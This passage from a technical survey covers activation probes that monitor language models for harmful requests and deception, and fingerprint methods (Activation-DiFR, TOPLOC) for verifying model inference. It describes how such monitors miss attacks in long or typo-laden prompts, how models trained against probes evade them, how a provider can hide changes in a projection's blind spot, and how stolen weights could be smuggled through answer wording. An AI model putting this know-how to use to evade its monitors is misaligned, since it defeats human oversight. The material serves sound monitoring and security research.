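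Most of the probes were trained only on prompts of under about 10,000 tokens, because storing activations for longer ones is expensive. The test set included prompts close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens, in which a harmful request accompanied a large amount of ordinary code.

| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Overall weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
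| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.35% |
| Attention probe with sliding windows | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

Averaging token scores fails on long prompts because the ordinary tokens outweigh the harmful ones. Suppose a harmful request has 500 tokens that each score +5, and every other token scores −1. The average is +2 in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, but −0.997 in a prompt of 900,000, almost the same as the −1 for a prompt with no harmful request. An attention probe can handle longer prompts, but it eventually fails too. If it gives each harmful token 100 times the weight of an ordinary one, the request receives 99 per cent of the total weight in the short prompt but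 only 5 per cent in the long one, where the score is again negative.

Taking the highest score avoids this dilution but makes false alarms more likely as prompts get longer. If one harmless token in a million exceeds the threshold by chance, a 1,000-token prompt has a 0.1 per cent chance of a false alarm, and a 900,000-token prompt has a chance of about 59 per cent. The MultiMax probe, which takes each head's highest-scoring token, missed almost no long attacks but flagged 7.8 per cent of the long harmless prompts.

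Kramár and colleagues selected a compromise design for further tests. It computes an attention-weighted average within every window of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest of these averages. Text outside a request's window can't dilute it, and a single stray token usually counts for less than it would under a plain maximum.

None of these changes altered the activations, so the information was already present in the individual tokens, and averaging had removed nearly all of it. In sketching terms, averaging over tokens is a second compression on top of w. It has its own blind spot because very different sets of token scores can have the same average. Training the ordinary attention probe on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

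The selected probe's overall error was close to that of Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, although the uncertainty in these figures is large. However, the probe missed 26 per cent of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation, compared with 14 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 42 per cent of attacks that another model had reworded, compared with 21 per cent.

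The comparison may be somewhat unfair to linear probes. On a collection of public datasets, the linear probe from the same training software had a median AUROC of 0.81, while an ordinary logistic regression reached about 0.95. Kramár and colleagues suspect that settings tuned for larger probes caused the gap. Such settings don't affect the dilution in long prompts, but they might explain part of the linear probe's weaker performance on other tests.

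Kramár and colleagues also ran into the overfitting described earlier for adaptive data analysis when they searched for better probe designs. They generated about 2,500 designs with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that repeatedly has a language model rewrite programs and keeps the best ones. Every design was scored on the same validation data, and the scores influenced later designs. The final designs were among the best on the test data too, but they had improved less there than on the validation data, and the researchers attribute much of the early progress to random variation.

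### Typos

In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) cite an estimate that more than 40 per cent of real inputs to language models contain typing or grammatical errors. They trained a linear probe to recognise malicious prompts, using 168,440 examples from 29 public datasets. The probe read Llama-3.1-8B's activation at the last token of the user's message.

They then added ordinary typos near the end of each test prompt, such as a mistyped letter, a misplaced capital or a wrong full stop, changing 3.3 characters on average. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, the detection rate fell from 97.4 to 85.4 per cent. The AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, because the probe still ranked most prompts correctly. But the typos pushed more malicious prompts below the threshold than harmless ones above it, and no new threshold could restore the original detection rate without raising the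 false-positive rate.

The model itself usually understood the altered prompts, but its activation at a mistyped token turned by 43 to 56 degrees on average, with almost no change in length. A turn of this size moves the activation by 73 to 94 per cent of its length. The effect fell below 15 per cent of its initial size within about ten tokens, so a probe that reads only the last token is vulnerable mainly when the typo is close to that token.

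Several comparisons show that the information had survived. Probes that read every token lost at most half a percentage point. A multi-layer probe at the last token lost 12.5 points, slightly more than the linear one, so a more powerful classifier in the same place didn't help. Training the same last-token linear probe on prompts with random typos raised detection to 93.8 per cent, so most of what it had missed was still readable there, but in a direction that a probe trained on clean text didn't use.

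Reading at a later position worked better still. David and colleagues appended a fixed text of about 30 tokens to the user's message, trained and applied the probe at the end of it, and then discarded the text so that the model could answer as usual. The probe then detected 98.65 per cent of malicious prompts with typos and 99.26 per cent of those without. The extra tokens added less than four milliseconds when the model handled one prompt at a time. Tillman and Mossing had used a related technique for a different purpose. They added a question about the monitored property and read the activations after it, which made their probes more accurate, especially with few labelled examples.

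Typos spread through the whole message were harder for the probes to handle. With errors in every second word, the attention probe lost 3.8 points and a multi-layer probe that averages over all tokens lost 16.8. The model's own answers also changed more often, so some of the information may really have been lost.

A change of topic or source reduced the probes' performance more than any of these typos did. When David and colleagues tested probes on datasets left out of training, with no typos added, the AUROC fell from 0.998 to between 0.81 and 0.92, depending on the type of probe. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, the linear probe detected only 38.9 per cent of malicious prompts, and 47.2 per cent with the added text.

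### Numerical noise

The same prompt doesn't always produce exactly the same activations. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding three numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result. The order may change when a server processes more prompts at once. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) measured how such differences affect 768 probes on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

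In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format widely used for language models, changing the number of prompts processed together moved the activations by about 1 per cent of their length. But across all the set-ups Khatri compared, probes that read the end of the prompt changed only 0.076 per cent of their verdicts.

The verdicts became less stable once the model started writing. At the twentieth generated token, 2.8 per cent of them differed between two runs. When the two runs had produced the same tokens everywhere Khatri checked, only 0.15 per cent of verdicts changed, compared with 12.9 per cent when the tokens differed. About a fifth of the cases had differing tokens, and these account for nearly all the changed verdicts.

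Small errors change a model's next token much more easily than a probe's decision, because the model chooses among roughly 100,000 tokens and the top two are often nearly tied. In bfloat16, changing the number of prompts processed together altered the first generated token in 2.1 per cent of cases, and by the twentieth token a quarter of the texts differed. The probes therefore gave different results because they were applied to different texts, not because the activations had lost information or the probes were reading an unsuitable direction.

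Most of these changes in verdicts don't show up in the usual summary statistics. At the twentieth token, accuracy differed between runs by only 0.31 percentage points, because almost as many verdicts switched in one direction as in the other. Anyone who wants to check a particular verdict later needs to know how often individual verdicts change. Khatri recommends running the finished text through the model again under fixed numerical conditions before applying the probe. With 32-bit numbers, changing only the number of prompts processed together altered none of 201,960 verdicts.

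Khatri's probes classified film reviews and spam messages, tasks in which the two classes are fairly easy to tell apart. A safety probe with a strict threshold and harder cases would probably have more scores close to the boundary, so more of its verdicts would change.

### Successor models

Retraining changes a model far more than rounding does. Tsatsos tested whether a probe for harmful requests still works after the model it was built for has been trained further. He used four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and two successors of each: the developer's chat model and a reasoning model. The reasoning model was made by distillation, in this case by training the base model on about 800,000 examples prepared with the stronger model DeepSeek-R1.

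The training and test prompts came from XSTest, which was designed to defeat keyword matching. It pairs safe questions, such as how to kill a Python process, with unsafe ones, such as how to kill a person. For each model, Tsatsos measured the direction from the average activation on safe prompts to the average on unsafe ones. Distillation rotated this direction by 30 to 35 degrees, but the old probe's AUROC, which started between 0.88 and 0.93, changed by only −0.011 to +0.010.

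The blind spot helps the developer here, because movement at right angles to w doesn't change the score. Tsatsos calculated that if the whole turn had reduced the separation between safe and unsafe prompts along w, the old probe would have kept 82 to 86 per cent of the separation available in the new model. It kept 88 to 98 per cent, so part of the turn probably lay in directions the probe doesn't read. Directions unrelated to safety, such as one separating long prompts from short ones, turned by similar amounts, so the angle between two models' directions is a poor guide to whether a probe will still work.

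The same probes did much worse on new prompts. On OR-Bench, a separate collection of harmful requests and harmless ones that sound harmful, the base models' probes had AUROCs between 0.67 and 0.84. A classifier trained on the same prompts as the probes, but using only the characters of the text, reached 0.64. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29 to 42 per cent of the harmless requests that sounded harmful, but at most 3 per cent of ordinary instructions. Evidently, they had learned to respond partly to how harmful a request sounded.

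Their thresholds didn't transfer either. A threshold that caught 90 per cent of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19 to 34 per cent in OR-Bench. The experiment shows that replacing the model harmed these probes less than replacing the test data did. It doesn't show whether the activations contained a better signal, because Tsatsos didn't train a probe on OR-Bench.

### Deception probes on unfamiliar data

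The evidence that probes learn the wrong direction is more direct for deception. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B with scenarios in which the model plays a deceptive role. They tested it on three datasets. Two are about insider trading, one in which the model reports on its trades and one in which it confirms or denies wrongdoing. The third is about sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability.

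They also trained probes on each test set to find out what the activations contained. These probes used only the first 100 principal components of the role-playing activations, which are the directions along which those activations varied most.

| Test set | AUROC, trained on role-playing | AUROC, trained on the test set's own kind of data |
|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, report | 0.71 | 0.94 |
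| Insider trading, confirmation | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Sandbagging | 0.61 | 0.87 |

The needed information was present in all three cases, even after a reduction to 100 numbers. Yoo and Skapars then looked for a smaller set of components on which a probe trained only on role-playing would also work elsewhere. They used labels from the test sets to choose the components, and found sets of 8 to 15 on which such a probe nearly matched the specially trained ones. The original probe had given the most weight to components other than the ones that transferred, so it had apparently relied on features specific to the role-playing scenarios.

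A developer who has no labelled examples of the new kind of deception can't choose components this way. Yoo and Skapars had a language model read example texts for each component and judge whether the component represented something general. Using the 19 components it rated highest raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.88 on insider-trading reports, but only from 0.61 to 0.66 on sandbagging. A successful direction exists in both cases, but it is still difficult to find in advance.

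Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, identified some things that probes detect instead of truth. They had three models play characters who deny established facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and tested eight published probes on the answers. Many failed, especially when true and false answers followed the same character description. Several of the probes' training sets had used different instructions for honest and dishonest answers, so a probe could have succeeded on them by detecting the instruction.

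Further tests separate truth from other properties that usually accompany it. In one, the model has to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The answer "(13)" is true but breaks the formatting rule, while "[11]" is false but follows it. A probe that tracks obedience to instructions rather than truth will score the false answer higher. In other tests, false answers were more probable than true ones, or the character had a false belief. Each of the eight probes failed at least one test. Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new linear probe on simple facts and on answers that conflict with instructions, and it passed every test. Since a single weighted sum was enough to pass, the earlier probes had failed because of their training data.

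The role-playing results depend partly on what counts as a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues compare each answer with what the model says as an ordinary assistant, so when the model plays a flat-earther, the character's sincere answer counts as false. A probe that tracked the character's beliefs would fail their test, but it might still help detect when the character says something it doesn't believe.

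Deception may also be too varied for one direction to capture. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, improved the AUROC by 0.032 with a single general probe and by 0.108 when they matched a probe to each type of deception. The larger figure is an upper limit, because they chose the best probe for each type after seeing the results. The difference suggests that developers should decide which kinds of deception worry them most before they collect training data.

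*The Geometry of Lies* (2026) notes that a lie probe can be nearly perfect on the kind of data it was trained on and worse than guessing on another kind. It describes results from Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest answers. One set contains lies about hazardous knowledge. A language model that read the transcripts couldn't detect these lies, because the text doesn't show what knowledge the lying model has. The tested probes that were trained on other kinds of lies missed them too. Only a probe trained on the benchmark itself detected them, so the activations contained evidence that the text lacked.

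Changing how a probe represents its input may help it on new data, even without new labels. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes each activation by its relation to a set of reference examples. Ordinary probes trained on one collection of mathematics problems and tested on another had an AUROC of 0.63, while probes using this representation reached 0.75. The two kinds of probe performed about equally at detecting harmful content. With labelled examples of the new data, a developer can also refit the probe.

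None of these experiments used models or texts adapted to the probe. Models optimised against a fixed probe have been able to evade it, according to *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), which studies how to make such training safer.

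## Random projections and compressed logs of activations

A developer who trains a better probe may want to apply it to old conversations. This requires the activations from those conversations, which are normally discarded soon after they are computed. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) calculate in *TOPLOC* that storing the last-layer activations for 100,000 queries of 4,096 tokens each would take 6.7 terabytes for Llama-3.1-70B, whose activations have 8,192 entries per token. The model has 80 layers, so a complete record would take more than 500 terabytes. Their method stores 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, about a thousandth of the 262 kilobytes that one layer's uncompressed activations take up in the smaller Llama-3.1-8B.

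Compressed logs of this kind come from research on a different problem, checking companies that run models for other people. Such a provider can save money by using a smaller model or less precise numbers, and it can add hidden instructions to the prompt. Its customers see only the text. Karvonen and colleagues cite an evaluation of companies that offered the Kimi K2 model, which found that some reached only 61 to 72 per cent similarity to a reference version in how the model used software tools. In this research, the verifier suspects the operator and has a copy of the model that it trusts. In activation monitoring, by contrast, the developer usually trusts its own servers but not necessarily the model or its users.

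### Activation-DiFR step by step

Activation-DiFR is Karvonen and colleagues' name for the fingerprint check described earlier. Both sides generate a matrix P from a shared random seed. Its k rows each have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. For each token's activation h, the provider logs the fingerprint f = Ph.

The verifier gets h′ by replaying the finished answer through the trusted copy, then averages the distance ‖f − Ph′‖ over a batch of tokens and compares the average with a threshold. Replay is typically three to five times as fast as generating the text, because the trusted copy can process all the tokens in parallel.

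For example, let P have the rows ½(1, 1, −1, 1) and ½(1, −1, 1, 1), and suppose replay gives the activation (3, 1, 2, 0), whose fingerprint is (1, 2). An honest provider with different hardware might have computed (3.02, 1, 1.98, 0) and logged (1.02, 2), which is 0.02 away from the replayed fingerprint. A provider that ran a degraded model might have computed (3.4, 0.8, 2.2, 0.2) and logged (1.1, 2.5), which is 0.51 away. A threshold of 0.1 would accept the first log and reject the second.

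The verifier sets the threshold by replaying honest runs from several kinds of trusted hardware. A few tokens have extreme distances even in honest runs, so Karvonen and colleagues cap the distances before averaging, usually at a value that 99.9 per cent of honest tokens stay below. In some of their tests, a well-chosen cap cut the number of tokens needed by more than a factor of five.

### How much evidence a few numbers provide

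Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, with nine configurations for each model. One was the reference. Four were honest variations that used another type of graphics processor, divided the work among several processors or ran different software. The other four each had one fault:

- weights stored in 4 bits instead of 16 (4-bit quantisation)
- an 8-bit cache, which holds the results from earlier tokens that the model reuses
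- a slightly higher temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more random
- the wrong random seed for choosing tokens.

Each configuration produced about a million tokens in response to 2,000 prompts.

On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the AUROC for detecting 4-bit quantisation was 0.991 from one token and 0.9997 from two. Karvonen and colleagues also report a stricter AUROC that considers only thresholds with a false-positive rate below 1 per cent, and guessing again gives 0.5. By that measure, the score was 0.67 from one token, 0.985 from two and perfect from four. The 8-bit cache changes the activations less, and it took 16 tokens to reach 0.998.

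With eight numbers per token, an estimate of a squared length is typically off by as much as 50 per cent. But that is accurate enough when a degraded model produces discrepancies several times as large as those from honest hardware. Averaging over tokens also reduces the error, provided the discrepancies don't all point in the same direction.

When the two kinds of discrepancy are closer in size, the verifier needs more data. The hardest case in the experiments was an 8-bit cache on Qwen3-30B-A3B with different GPUs on the two sides. The table below gives the bytes per token needed to reach a given score on the strict measure, at one byte per number.

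| Required score | Activation-DiFR | TOPLOC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.4 | 7.3 |
| 0.99 | 2 | 14.5 |
| 0.999 | 7.25 | 32 |
| 0.9999 | 30 | 54 |

The 7.25 bytes correspond to eight numbers for 29 of every 32 tokens. When both sides used the same type of processor, either method reached 0.9999 with less than one byte per token.

### TOPLOC: keeping the largest entries

TOPLOC records the 128 largest entries of the last layer's activation once every 32 tokens, rather than a random projection. Ong and colleagues chose large entries because rounding affects them least. A small entry often results from two large numbers nearly cancelling, in which case a tiny error in either number can change it completely.

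Their measurements support this choice. A stored number's exponent gives its rough size as a power of two. Over 2,000 queries, 99.5 per cent of the 128 largest entries had the same exponent in the original run and the replay, compared with 91.5 per cent of all 4,096 entries.

Storing an entry directly would take four bytes for its position and two for its value. Ong and colleagues avoid storing the positions by encoding each position and value together in a polynomial. Exactly one polynomial of degree at most 127 passes through 128 points with different positions, and it has 128 coefficients. The coefficients take two bytes each, or 256 in total, and a number needed for decoding takes two more. The method uses modular arithmetic on whole numbers because decimals would add rounding errors.

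Suppose a log records the two largest entries of the activation (3, 1, 2, 0), which are 3 in position 1 and 2 in position 3. The line 5x + 9 passes through both points if we keep only remainders after division by 11, since its values at x = 1 and x = 3 are 14 and 24, which leave 3 and 2. The log stores only the coefficients 5 and 9. If the replayed activation also has its largest entries in positions 1 and 3, the verifier evaluates the line there and recovers the right values. If another model's activation has its largest entries in positions 2 and 4, the verifier gets 8 and 7, which are unrelated to that activation.

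The verifier rejects a log if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the mantissas differ too much on average. Ong and colleagues found that honest runs on different hardware and software never had more than 28 mismatches, while runs with altered prompts had at least 67 and runs with a different model at least 125, so the method made no mistakes in these tests. They acknowledge that 8-bit numbers produce a much smaller gap, and that slight fine-tuning or a small change to the prompt would be harder to detect.

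Later tests confirm that TOPLOC is weak at detecting small changes. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) reports that TOPLOC detected 83 per cent of tampering tailored to it. When Baser and colleagues simulated providers cutting costs, TOPLOC caught 97 per cent of cases with skipped layers, but only 73 per cent with simplified weight matrices and 62 per cent with 4-bit weights. They were promoting a competing method, for which they report a 96 per cent detection rate under tailored tampering. But Karvonen and colleagues also conclude that TOPLOC's single threshold is too coarse for quantisation. Even after they fitted new thresholds for their own comparison, TOPLOC needed more bytes than random projections.

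A likely reason is that every number in a random projection mixes all the entries of the activation, so a small change spread over thousands of entries affects all of them. TOPLOC uses only the 128 largest entries, so changes to the other 3,968 have no effect unless one of them grows large enough to enter the list. Which entries it uses depends on the activation, so TOPLOC isn't a linear sketch and the theorems about adaptive queries don't cover it. It still isn't safe against a provider that adapts, as the results with tailored tampering show.

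### Consistent text and authentic text

A matching fingerprint shows that the activations correspond to the text, but not that the model wrote the text, because a model also computes activations when it reads text that others wrote.

This became a practical concern when Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on outside contributors' computers. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how contributors generated solutions to problems and attached TOPLOC fingerprints, which slowed generation by only about 1 per cent. But a contributor could have had a small model write the solution and the correct model merely read it, and the fingerprints would still have been valid. Jaghouar and colleagues therefore also checked the probability that the correct model gave each token, because text from a smaller model contains a noticeable group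 of tokens to which the correct model gives a probability near zero.

Karvonen and colleagues' experiments show the same limit. A wrong seed or a higher temperature changes which tokens the model chooses, but not the activations it computes for a given text. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, Activation-DiFR's strict score for both faults was about 0.51, hardly better than guessing, and it didn't improve with more tokens.

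A companion method, Token-DiFR, checks the choice of tokens. Many systems pick each token by adding random noise to the model's score for every candidate and taking the highest total. If the verifier knows the seed, it can generate the same noise, repeat the choice and measure how far the provider's token scores below the top candidate. Honest runs usually match the verifier's choice on more than 98 per cent of tokens. The method stores only the text and the seed, but it needs up to 300 tokens to detect 4-bit quantisation as reliably as Activation-DiFR does with two. A matching token provides no evidence of a fault, and the quantised Qwen3-30B-A3B still chose the same token as the reference 93 per cent of the time.

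A mismatch doesn't show what caused it. Karvonen and colleagues used Token-DiFR to compare five commercial versions of Llama-3.1-8B with their own. Two of the providers whose versions diverged used an older prompt format, which probably explains much of the difference and isn't a sign of cheating.

Checking token choices also limits what a compromised server can hide in its output. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) consider an intruder who smuggles a model's weights out of a data centre by encoding them in the wording of ordinary answers. A separate, trusted server replays the recorded text with the same seed and looks for tokens that the model wouldn't have chosen. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that this reduces the share of traffic that can carry stolen data to under 0.5 per cent. Stealing a one-terabyte model through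 1,000 gigabytes of daily traffic would then take more than 200 days instead of one.

They add that their scheme offers no protection if the model reveals its weights as part of its intended behaviour. The same limitation applies to every check based on replay. If a model has learned to deceive its users and the server runs it correctly, the trusted copy computes the same activations and the fingerprints match. A fingerprint can therefore confirm that a probe is reading the right activations, but not that the probe's verdict is correct.

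### Why knowing the projection is not enough

A provider that knows P, and therefore its blind spot, still has to run the correct model to produce valid fingerprints, because it needs the correct value of Ph before it can hide anything in the blind spot. It only has to run the model up to the layer that the log records, but TOPLOC records the last layer, so the provider has to run the whole model.

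Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, makes a similar point about a cryptographic method for the same task. A valid proof shows that the provider has a correct computation for the text, but not which machine carried it out. Song argues that producing the computation afterwards costs at least as much as doing the work honestly, so a provider can't save money that way.

The argument from cost does not fully hold for fingerprints. Reading a finished text takes as many calculations as writing it, but reading is several times faster because the model can process the tokens in parallel. A provider may therefore still save money by writing with a small model and reading with the correct one, so fingerprints also need a check on the choice of tokens.

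An attacker could also try to predict the fingerprint without running the correct model. Ong and colleagues doubt this would work, because a small model that could reproduce a large model's last-layer activations would be as capable as the large one. This argument is persuasive for complete activations but less so for short fingerprints, since a model might learn to predict eight numbers without matching the large model in other respects. *SVIP* (2024) tested whether attackers could imitate its fingerprints this way. Its fingerprints depend on a secret that changes after every 400 to 600 queries, so an attacker can collect only a few examples for each secret.

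### Hardware noise as the tolerance

Since the threshold leaves room for hardware noise, a provider whose changes stay within that room passes the check.

How much difference from the reference to allow is partly a matter of judgement. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of the honest configurations used different software from the rest and agreed with the reference on only 95 per cent of tokens. The faulty configuration with an 8-bit cache agreed on 96 per cent, so any threshold that accepted the different software would also have accepted the 8-bit cache. Karvonen and colleagues removed the different software from the honest group for their main results on this model, and they note that users have to decide which differences to accept.

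*TAO* (2025) measured noise by comparing individual operations, such as one matrix multiplication, across four types of graphics processor. For transformers, the family of networks that includes language models, the observed errors were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical worst case under the standard for computer arithmetic. With thresholds based on the observed errors, none of the attacks it tested succeeded and the check raised no false alarms, even when the thresholds were three times as loose.

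Song points out that any tolerance that allows for honest rounding must also allow deliberate changes of the same size. For example, a provider could ignore earlier tokens to which the model pays so little attention that leaving them out changes the result by less than rounding does. For Qwen3-4B, Song estimates that this could save at most 12 to 15 per cent of the computation for texts of 4,000 tokens, and 34 to 55 per cent for texts of 16,000 to 32,000. These limits assume that the provider knows in advance which tokens it can ignore.

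Savings of this kind are a problem for customers who pay for the full computation, but they would rarely affect a probe. In Khatri's experiments, described earlier, numerical noise of about 1 per cent of an activation's length almost never changed a probe's classification of a prompt. However, a deliberate change can affect a probe far more than noise of the same length. Suppose the activation has length 100 and 4,096 entries, and the probe's weight vector w has length 1. Random noise of length 1 typically changes the score by about 1/64, or 0.016, because it spreads over all the dimensions. A change of length 1 along w moves the score by 1, but a check on length alone can't distinguish it from the noise.

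An auditor can avoid this problem by applying the probe to the replayed activations instead of relying on the server's reported scores. The trusted copy has its own rounding errors, but nobody has chosen them to change the probe's output.

### Storing the text or storing projections

Replay also solves the storage problem. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token's number in the vocabulary fits into three bytes. Storing one layer's activations for the 100,000 long queries would take 6.7 terabytes, while storing their text this way takes about 1.2 gigabytes. Anyone with the text and the right version of the model can recompute the activations at every layer, apart from rounding, and apply probes that didn't exist when the conversation took place.

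*Lingtai* (2026) provides some evidence that replay closely reproduces a model's internal computation. It used a different kind of fingerprint, which exact replay reproduced with a cosine similarity of 0.99996, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. The replayed text has to be accurate, though. Corrupting a single token left 99.3 per cent of the fingerprints closest to their own originals, but corrupting a block of 128 tokens, typically a quarter of the answer, reduced this to between 74 and 77 per cent.

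A useful log must therefore contain everything the model read, including hidden instructions, the results of software tools and any reasoning that the user didn't see. It should record token IDs as well as characters, because the same characters can be split into tokens in more than one way. The developer also has to keep the weights of every version it deployed and note the number format each one used.

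Outside verifiers often can't meet these conditions. Song notes that the customers of a company with secret weights have neither the weights nor the full context, and *VeriLLM* (2025) objects that TOPLOC needs a trusted third party to rerun the model. A developer that monitors its own model has the weights and the context and can rerun the model itself, so these objections mostly don't apply.

A log that contains only projections is much less useful. If a developer stores 32 random measurements of each activation h and later trains a new probe with weights w, it can estimate the score w·h from the stored numbers. The error is roughly ‖w‖‖h‖/√32, or 18 per cent of the maximum score for vectors of these lengths. Two unrelated directions in 4,096 dimensions typically give a score of only 1.6 per cent of that maximum, so a signal would have to be about eleven times stronger than this background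 to equal the error. Later analysis cannot reduce the error for an individual activation without further information, because the projection has removed the rest of the activation.

Projections fitted to the data preserve more than random ones. *PocketRL* (2026), a paper on training language models on a single graphics card, reports that in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the 128 directions along which activations were largest held on average 67.7 per cent of their squared length, compared with an expected 7.3 per cent for 128 random directions. In the experiments by Yoo and Skapars, 100 directions chosen this way were enough for good deception probes, as long as the probes had suitable training data. But directions fitted to ordinary activations are poorly suited to detecting tampering, because an altered model may deviate in directions along which ordinary activations are small.

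A developer that keeps the text doesn't have to make this choice, because it can recompute the activations and take any measurement later, including random checks selected after the log is fixed. But replaying the text takes computing power, comes too late to stop a harmful answer, and is impossible if the developer has promised to delete its users' text.

Fingerprints remain useful alongside a text log because replay alone shows only what the trusted copy computes. If an intruder had replaced the model on the server, the recomputed activations would still look normal. A stored fingerprint of the original activations would reveal the difference, and it takes only a few bytes per token. It can also reveal that the log is incomplete. In Ong and colleagues' tests, one altered prompt added only a short instruction to praise tacos, and every replay without that instruction failed the check.

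## Fresh randomness: new projections, refitted probes and late checks

A fingerprint misses any change in the blind spot of its matrix, and a provider that knows the matrix can keep its changes there. An auditor can prevent this by drawing a new random matrix after the provider has settled on its activations. The difference between those activations and the correct ones then doesn't depend on the new matrix, so the guarantee for inputs fixed in advance applies, however much the provider knew about earlier matrices.

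### What a new projection recovers

Suppose that d = 4096 and that a hidden discrepancy z has a squared length of 100 and lies in the kernel of the old 32-row matrix, so its old sketch is zero. The auditor now projects z onto a new random subspace of k = 32 dimensions. The share of z's squared length that this subspace captures varies from draw to draw, with mean k/d, or 1/128, and a relative standard deviation of

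√( 2(d − k) / (k(d + 2)) ) ≈ 0.25.

The squared length of the projection is therefore about 0.78 on average. Multiplying it by 128 gives an estimate that averages 100 and is typically off by about 25.

This measurement is crude, but the auditor mainly wants to know whether z is close to zero. The estimate falls below half the true value in about 0.8 per cent of draws, and below a tenth of it in about one draw in 50 billion. Averaging four new projections halves the typical error.

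The 32 stored numbers are not enough for this. The auditor needs z itself, or both of the activations used to compute it. The new matrix also stops being fresh once the provider learns the pass-or-fail result.

### Renewing the sketch and what it costs

The simplest schedule uses a new sketch for every query, so the storage or computation it needs grows in proportion to the number of queries. A system that keeps only sketches must prepare them all in advance. At 32 rows each, 128 sketches take up 4,096 numbers per activation, as many as the activation itself. A live monitor still has access to the activation, so a new sketch requires only computation. A new 32-row projection takes about 262,000 arithmetic operations per token, 16 times as many as the attention probe described earlier but far fewer than running a second language model.

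Sketch switching uses fewer copies by moving to the next sketch only when the published answer changes. Woodruff and Zhou give thresholds for keeping the answer within a fraction ε of the truth. Each sketch is accurate to within ε/8, and the algorithm repeats its last answer while that answer is within a fraction ε/2 of the active sketch's estimate.

The proof fixes the attacker's coin tosses in advance, so while the published answer stays the same, the attacker's next inputs depend only on what it has already seen. One could therefore write down the whole sequence of inputs before drawing the active sketch's random numbers. The published answer first depends on those numbers when the sketch's estimate moves away from it, and the algorithm then stops using that sketch.

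The number of copies depends on how many times the true value can change noticeably, which Woodruff and Zhou call the flip number. Suppose 4,096 counters start at zero, can only go up and stay below 1,000. Their squared length can grow from 1 to about 4 billion, which allows about 230 successive increases of 10 per cent. For ε = 0.1, the theorem uses changes an eighth of that size, so about 1,760 copies are needed. Each copy must also have an eighth of the error, which takes 64 times as many rows as a sketch with accuracy ε, because the number of rows grows with the inverse square of the error.

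Other methods need less memory for data of this kind. When the squared length has risen by 10 per cent, an error of 10 per cent in the rise changes the total by only about 1 per cent, so a rough sketch of the rise is enough. Woodruff and Zhou use this fact to build difference estimators, and show that they need little more memory than an ordinary sketch. Another method needs no new randomness. If the answer changes only a few times, the algorithm can publish only a limited number of different answer sequences, and the answers determine the attacker's inputs. A single sketch with a small enough failure probability is then likely to be right whichever sequence occurs.

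An activation's score can jump at every token, so a monitor that published precise scores would soon use up its supply of projections. A monitor that reports only alarms changes its answer less often, and by the same argument it needs a new projection only after each alarm. With a 32-row projection and discrepancies whose squared length is ten times the alarm threshold, the chance that the projection misses any of them before its first alarm is at most about 2 per cent, even over a billion queries.

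Another option is the earlier defence of using a new block of rows for each round of queries. Cohen and Stemmer note that a block needs only about log k rows to stay accurate for polynomially many queries if the senders see no answers until the round is complete. A verifier that announces its audit results once a week would use 52 blocks a year, however many tokens it checked. The drawback is that a provider with an innocent fault might not hear about it for a week.

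Cohen and Stemmer also propose studying models that periodically replace their compressing layer while keeping their accuracy on ordinary inputs. The new layer would retain different information, so directions an attacker had learned from earlier answers might become less useful. They give no bound for this defence. Replacing the layer in a trained network would take a lot of compute, because every later layer depends on its output and would need retraining. In a monitor, the developer would have to refit only the classifier that follows the projection.

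Replacing the matrix also makes old and new sketches incomparable, so a log must record which matrix produced each entry. Each replacement must be a new matrix rather than a reused one. A monitor that cycles through ten fixed matrices with 32 rows each is equivalent to a fixed sketch with 320 rows that uses 32 of them for each answer. Hardt and Woodruff's attack applies to a sketch of that size when d = 4096.

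### Committing first and checking later

An auditor who wants to use a matrix drawn later needs the original activations, which take a lot of space to store. With commitments, the provider stores the activations for a while instead, and the auditor keeps only a short code that prevents the provider from changing them.

A Merkle tree produces such a code. The provider computes a hash of each entry, a short string that in practice no other data will produce. It then hashes these strings in pairs, and repeats this with the results until one string, the root, is left. To open an entry later, the provider sends it with the neighbouring hash at each level of the tree, and the verifier recomputes the root. For 4,096 entries, this takes 12 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 384 bytes.

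Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, use Merkle trees to check whether a server ran the right model. The verifier doesn't need a copy of the model, only a published commitment to its weights. The protocol has four steps:

1. The server answers a query and sends the root of a Merkle tree over its trace, the list of all the activations it computed.
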